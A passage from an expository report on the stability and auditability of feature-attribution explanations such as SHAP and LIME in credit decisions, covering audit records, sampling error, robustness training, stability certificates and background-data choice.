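One reply is that fixed, documented procedures take away much of the bank's freedom. If a bank commits to a method, settings, background data and a rule for choosing seeds before any applications arrive, it cannot choose among explanations case by case. The two methods in the US commentary show that a procedure can be this definite. A fixed procedure also gives the auditor something to check. Once the background and the treatment of missing features are fixed, each feature has one correct Shapley value,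 so disagreement between runs is error, even though Bordt and colleagues are right that no mathematical fact singles out one correct explanation of a complicated model.

The reply has limits, because a bank could commit in advance to a procedure that tends to hide awkward reasons. Bordt and colleagues argue that even an examiner with the full code and data would struggle to show that a reasonable-looking setting was wrong. Letting the regulator choose or approve the procedure would solve only part of this problem, since the bank would still choose the model. This is one more reason to test decisions as well as explanations.

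### What an audit record should contain

An auditor needs enough information to repeat the original calculation and to see how typical its result was. For a SHAP explanation like Alice's, this means keeping the following:

| Item | What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The name of the method, all its settings and the rule for ranking features | The auditor ranks by signed scores when the bank ranked by absolute size |
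| Version | The model, the code that prepares its inputs and the explanation software | An update changes the scores, and the auditor blames chance |
| Seed | Every seed, including any for drawing background data and coalitions | The auditor can't repeat the run |
| Background data | The exact records, or a reliable way to retrieve them | The auditor compares the applicant with different people |
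| Number of runs | How many runs there were and how they led to the reasons in the notice | Nobody can tell whether the bank picked one run out of many |
| Spread of ranks | Each feature's highest and lowest rank, and how often it was among the main reasons | A chance result looks like a firm one |
| Output | All the scores, the average background output, the prediction and the notice itself | The auditor can't check the total or compare the lists |

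Recording a seed doesn't guarantee a repeatable run, because KernelSHAP's coalition seed doesn't always take effect. The bank should therefore replay a few explanations from its records and confirm that the scores match. Features with equal scores may also be ranked differently depending on the sorting routine.

The code that prepares the inputs can affect the explanation because many models split a category such as occupation into several yes-or-no columns. SHAP can score those columns separately or score occupation as one feature, and the two approaches may produce different main reasons for a decision. Hwang and colleagues scored whole features, partly because changing the columns independently can create impossible combinations, such as two values for a field that allows only one.

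Even a perfect replay shows only that the bank did get this list once, not whether most other runs would agree, so Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs. If the notice came with results showing that Alice's existing credit lines had ranked anywhere from second to eleventh in five runs, an auditor would know not to treat them as a firm reason.

Five runs are enough to reveal a problem that large, but not to measure it well. If a feature is among the main reasons in 70% of 20 runs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. With 100 runs, it is about 9 points. The bank could save computing time by doing five runs for every refusal and 100 only for a random sample, appeals, and cases where the first five runs disagree about the main reasons.

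## Can explanations be made more stable without making them worse?

Explanations can be made more stable without making them worse when the instability comes from sampling error. Each run then estimates the same set of scores with a different random error, so reducing that error makes the explanation both more stable and more accurate. This mostly takes more computing time. Sensitivity to the input is harder to reduce, because the remedies usually change the model or what the scores mean. An explanation can even become very stable by describing something the user didn't ask about.

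### Reducing sampling error

The obvious remedy is to draw more samples, although halving the error takes four times as many. The published guarantees are too cautious to help anyone choose a number. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's scores for $d$ superpixels settle to within $\epsilon$ if the number of samples is, apart from a constant and a logarithm, at least

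$$\frac{d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. With 20 superpixels, $d^7$ is already 1.28 billion. A similar theorem in *GLIME* (2023) has a factor of $2^{4d}$, which multiplies the number by 16 for each extra feature. These amounts are certainly enough, and LIME usually needs far fewer. The factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$ is more informative. It grows from 55 to about 9 million when the kernel width falls from 1 to 0.5, because a narrow kernel gives most variants almost no weight.

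Averaging several runs has much the same effect as drawing more samples in one run, but settling a close ranking can still take many runs. Hwang and colleagues report the scores from all five runs for Alice, the German Credit applicant whose main reasons changed completely. No feature made her top three in more than three of those runs. The two highest median scores were 0.055 for savings and 0.050 for the checking account. Savings ranged from 0.028 to 0.065 and checking from 0.025 to 0.065, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.016 for each. If the errors are independent, the bank would have to average about 90 runs before the gap of 0.005 was twice its standard error.

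S-LIME, from Zhou and colleagues, decides automatically when LIME has enough samples. Each time LIME is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be their estimated correlations with the part of the output still unexplained, and $s^2$ the variance that one sample contributes to the gap. S-LIME accepts the first candidate only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

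where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a different order in a repeat run. Otherwise it calculates how many samples would be enough and starts again. Suppose 1,000 samples give correlations of 0.10 and 0.09, each with an independent standard error of 0.01. The gap is then only half the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, so S-LIME would ask for $1{,}000 \times (1.645/0.5)^2 \approx 10{,}800$ samples. If the true gap is 0.01, two runs of that size would disagree about 2% of the time, down from 36%.

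Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times on each of 50 test records from two medical datasets. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between runs.

| Features compared | Breast cancer: LIME | Breast cancer: S-LIME | Sepsis: LIME | Sepsis: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME always had 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis, where the model has 600 inputs. Without a comparison at equal sample sizes, the table mostly shows the benefit of more samples. The test itself contributes by directing extra samples to close choices. It needs the upper limit because more samples can't settle an exact tie.

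*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin of error to each score. Its methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, give the same central scores as LIME and KernelSHAP would from the same samples, plus a 95% credible interval, which should contain the true score with 95% probability. To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues calculated them from 100 samples and counted how often they contained the score calculated from 10,000. BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the data, and BayesSHAP's 87.9% to 98.4%. The intervals account only for sampling error. If the model is highly nonlinear near the input, even the 10,000-sample score may describe it badly.

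The same calculation predicts how many more samples an explanation needs:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S$$

Here $S$ is the number of samples so far, $s^2$ is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit, and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of a sample. With $s^2 = 0.01$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and $W = 0.02$, the total comes to about 770. In the formula, $W$ is half the width of the interval, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. Making the full width $W$ takes four times as many samples. For pictures of the digit 4, the predicted number of samples ranged from 200 to 20,000, so a single setting for every input would waste samples on some and leave others with unreliable explanations.

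An interval reveals instability but doesn't reduce it. Even so, Slack and colleagues found that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were 53% more stable on average than the original methods, as measured by the local Lipschitz estimate with equal numbers of samples. BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on German Credit. The improvement probably comes from their "focused sampling", which runs the model on the variants whose outputs the current fit predicts with the least certainty. On photographs of French bulldogs, BayesLIME settled within a couple of hundred model runs with focused sampling, compared with more than 1,000 with random sampling.

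Extra coalitions can't correct for unrepresentative background data in SHAP. More background records help but require more model runs. "Compress then explain" (CTE) instead selects records that together resemble the whole training set. In tests by Hwang and colleagues with 100 records and the FT-Transformer, CTE cut disagreement about the leading feature on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0% of pairs. Disagreement was slightly higher with CTE than with random selection on German Credit (4.9% versus 4.4%) and Diabetes (7.3% versus 5.9%).

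### Making explanations less sensitive to the input

Averaging over a wider neighbourhood makes an explanation change more slowly, but it can also change the explanation's meaning. In the earlier example of $f(x) = x - x^3$, widening the neighbourhood reversed the sign of the score.

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. Weight decay, a standard training technique, penalises large weights. Smaller weights limit how steep a network can be, and the guarantee from Lin and colleagues implies that a less steep model has more stable occlusion and SHAP scores. They tested this by training networks with increasing weight decay on white wine data and three image collections, then adding random changes to the inputs. Shapley scores generally changed less as weight decay increased.

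Part of such a gain can be trivial, because halving every weight in a linear model halves the scores and their changes without altering any ranking. But Lin and colleagues saw similar improvements on the wine data and handwritten digits in rank correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. Accuracy hardly changed on three of the datasets, but strong weight decay reduced it on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

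In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) train for stable gradients more directly. The plain gradient changes direction where the model's contours bend, so their method, ATEX, flattens the contours around the training images. It moves an image slightly along its gradient, then at right angles to it, and trains the network to keep its output constant during the second step. If the output stays constant in every direction at right angles to the gradient, the gradient must keep pointing the same way.

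Tang and colleagues then searched for image changes that would move the highlighted area away from the most important pixels. When each pixel could change by up to 0.08, the rank correlation between the old and new maps on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, was 0.686 with ATEX and 0.536 with an ordinary softplus network. ATEX's accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 88.4% when it was trained for changes of only 0.02. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.783 with ATEX and 0.705 with the softplus network, with no visible loss of accuracy.

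These gains may not carry over to larger images. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues tested networks trained to resist harmful input changes. The networks' explanations were more stable on small datasets, but not on larger ones.

Kamath and colleagues also blame the measures for some of the apparent instability. Top-k overlap counts a highlighted pixel as lost even if it moves by one position. When they also counted a pixel as preserved if the new explanation highlighted one directly beside it, agreement for Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits rose from about 40% to above 90%. But this measure is lenient. Two random selections of 100 pixels from a 784-pixel picture would agree by about 70%.

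### What a stability certificate proves

Some researchers offer proofs, or "certificates", of stability, but these concern the model's prediction, not the scores. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, start with an explanation that selects features, such as the quarter with the highest SHAP scores. They blank out the rest and ask whether the prediction would stay the same if some of the blanked features were restored. In one example, the model predicted "goldfish" from a quarter of a photograph, but restoring one more patch changed the prediction to "axolotl".

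Nobody can check every combination, since 48 unselected patches allow $2^{48}$ of them. Xue and colleagues therefore replace the model with a smoothed version. It makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability $\lambda$, and averages the original model's outputs. Restoring a feature matters only in the copies that keep it, so no class probability can change by more than $\lambda$. In the worst case, the leading class loses $\lambda$ and the runner-up gains $\lambda$. The prediction is therefore safe for up to

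$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

restored features, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top two classes when the model sees only the selected features. If these are 90% and 10%, a $\lambda$ of ⅛ gives 3.2, so the certificate covers three features. A $\lambda$ of ¼ covers only one. The same formula, with the probabilities for the complete input, covers the removal of a few unselected features.

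Stronger certificates reduce accuracy because the model receives less of the input at a time. In tests by Xue and colleagues, the convolutional network ResNet50 lost more accuracy than the two transformers. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so a bank can't use it to certify explanations of the model it already has. The guarantee is also conservative, since predictions often stayed the same after changes to as much as half of the input when Xue and colleagues searched for harmful changes.

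Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid the need for smoothing by asking for less. They estimate the "stability rate", which is the share of all possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. This only requires trying random additions. The estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true rate, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of additions is at least

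$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

With both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, 738 additions are enough for any model and any number of features.

If 59 sampled additions are all harmless, that is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all additions are harmful. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying "hard" stability, but hard stability strictly means that no addition changes the prediction, which a sample like this can't prove. Suppose an explanation selects 16 of 64 patches, and one of the others always reverses the prediction when added. Only 4% of the possible additions of up to two patches include that patch, so the 5% bound holds even though the explanation isn't strictly stable.

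A certificate, together with a check that the selected features alone reproduce the original prediction, shows that these features are nearly enough to produce it. They don't show that another run would select the same features. LIME could highlight a dog's face in one run and its body in the next, and both selections could receive a certificate. Xue and colleagues point out that an explanation that selects every feature always receives one, because there are no features left to add.

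### A stable explanation of something else

SHAP with K-Means shows how rerun stability can mislead. Here, K-Means sorts the training records into 100 clusters, and SHAP uses each cluster's centre as a background record. The centres are much the same every time, so the explanations barely vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues compared these explanations with ones that used the whole training set as the background. The table shows the results for Give Me Some Credit.

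| Choice of 100 background records | Average distance from full-background scores, across models | Different top three from full background, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.006–0.010 | 6% |
| CTE | 0.006–0.009 | 16% |
| K-Means | 0.026–0.051 | 89% |

Across models, 78% to 90% of the K-Means comparisons exceeded the top-three baseline, so in practice the two explanations highlighted different sets of features. The decision-tree figures are the safest to rely on. For some neural networks, the two sets of explanations added up to different outputs, so the background may not be the only cause.

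Cluster centres can change a ranking because they hide unusual records. For example, a model might add 0.5 to an applicant's risk for more than two late payments, plus an amount proportional to debt. If 90% of past applicants had no late payments and 10% had ten, the average is one. An applicant with several late payments gets a score of 0.45 for them when compared with the real records, because a tenth of those records also incur the penalty. The score is 0.50 when the comparison is a single average record, which doesn't incur it. If the score for debt is 0.47 in both cases, using the average record changes the main reason from debt to late payments on every run.

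Hwang and colleagues don't call the difference an error. A Shapley value is defined partly by its background, so the K-Means scores may be correct as a different comparison, between the applicant and 100 typical profiles. That is useful only if someone wants this comparison. If a bank describes the scores as comparisons with its past applicants, the K-Means scores will often be consistent but wrong about the main reasons.

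With so few features in this dataset, SHAP can cover every coalition, so a bank can get full repeatability more simply by drawing 100 random records once and reusing them. Based on the decision-tree results, about 6% of applicants would get a different top three features than they would with the full background, instead of 89%. Rerunning the explanation would never reveal the remaining errors because they would be the same every time.

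### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Unlike stability tests, the parameter-randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 can detect an explanation that doesn't depend on the model. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares each new explanation with the original. Randomising all the weights removes everything the network learned, so its explanations should then look very different. Some gradient-based methods failed this test.

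Lin and colleagues repeated the test with occlusion, SHAP and other removal methods, and these methods passed. On the wine data, the correlation between their new and original explanations fell to almost zero once the whole network was random. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the correlation stayed at around 0.5. On handwritten digits, the correlations for those two methods fell only slightly.

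Both methods multiply gradients by a feature's value or its distance from a baseline, neither of which depends on the network's weights. This may explain some of the similarity, but it can't explain all of it, because occlusion also gives a score of zero to any feature that already equals its replacement value.

Lin and colleagues present the result as something their theory suggests, but their theorem shows only that similar models must have similar scores, which doesn't imply that different models have different ones. The experiment is therefore separate evidence. The test is still easy to pass, since a program that printed random numbers would also produce unrelated explanations before and after the network was changed. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by explaining the unchanged network twice.

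### Should an explanation be steadier than the model?

The randomisation test assumes that an explanation should change when the model's reasoning does. On that view, heavy smoothing can hide real changes. When the lender's limits for income and collateral are 1 and 1.01, the plain gradient attributes the loan entirely to income, while SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 2$ attributes about half to each. An auditor who wants to know which limit determined this loan needs the plain gradient. The applicant may learn more from SmoothGrad, because raising the income limit to 1.5 would increase the loan by only 0.01, since the collateral limit would cap it at 1.01.

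Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make a stronger case for stability when the aim is to understand the subject as well as the model. They consider it "imperative" that such explanations keep only the features the model uses consistently for similar inputs. This makes sense for a chemist who studies a model of wine quality to learn about wine. If a compound matters to the model for one bottle but not for an almost identical one, its importance is more likely to reflect a quirk of the network than a fact about wine.

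But consistent use doesn't make a feature relevant. If an image classifier recognises every cow by the grass around it, the grass is a stable feature. A filter for stability could also remove real thresholds, because their effects change abruptly. A doctor might then never learn that a drug becomes dangerous above a certain dose.

The argument for keeping only stable features is weakest for a refused loan applicant, because US rules entitle her to the factors the model actually considered, even if a slightly different application would have had different ones. The bank can reduce sampling error without violating that duty. If it also smooths the explanation, it should present the result as a description of similar applications and say how wide a range it covers.
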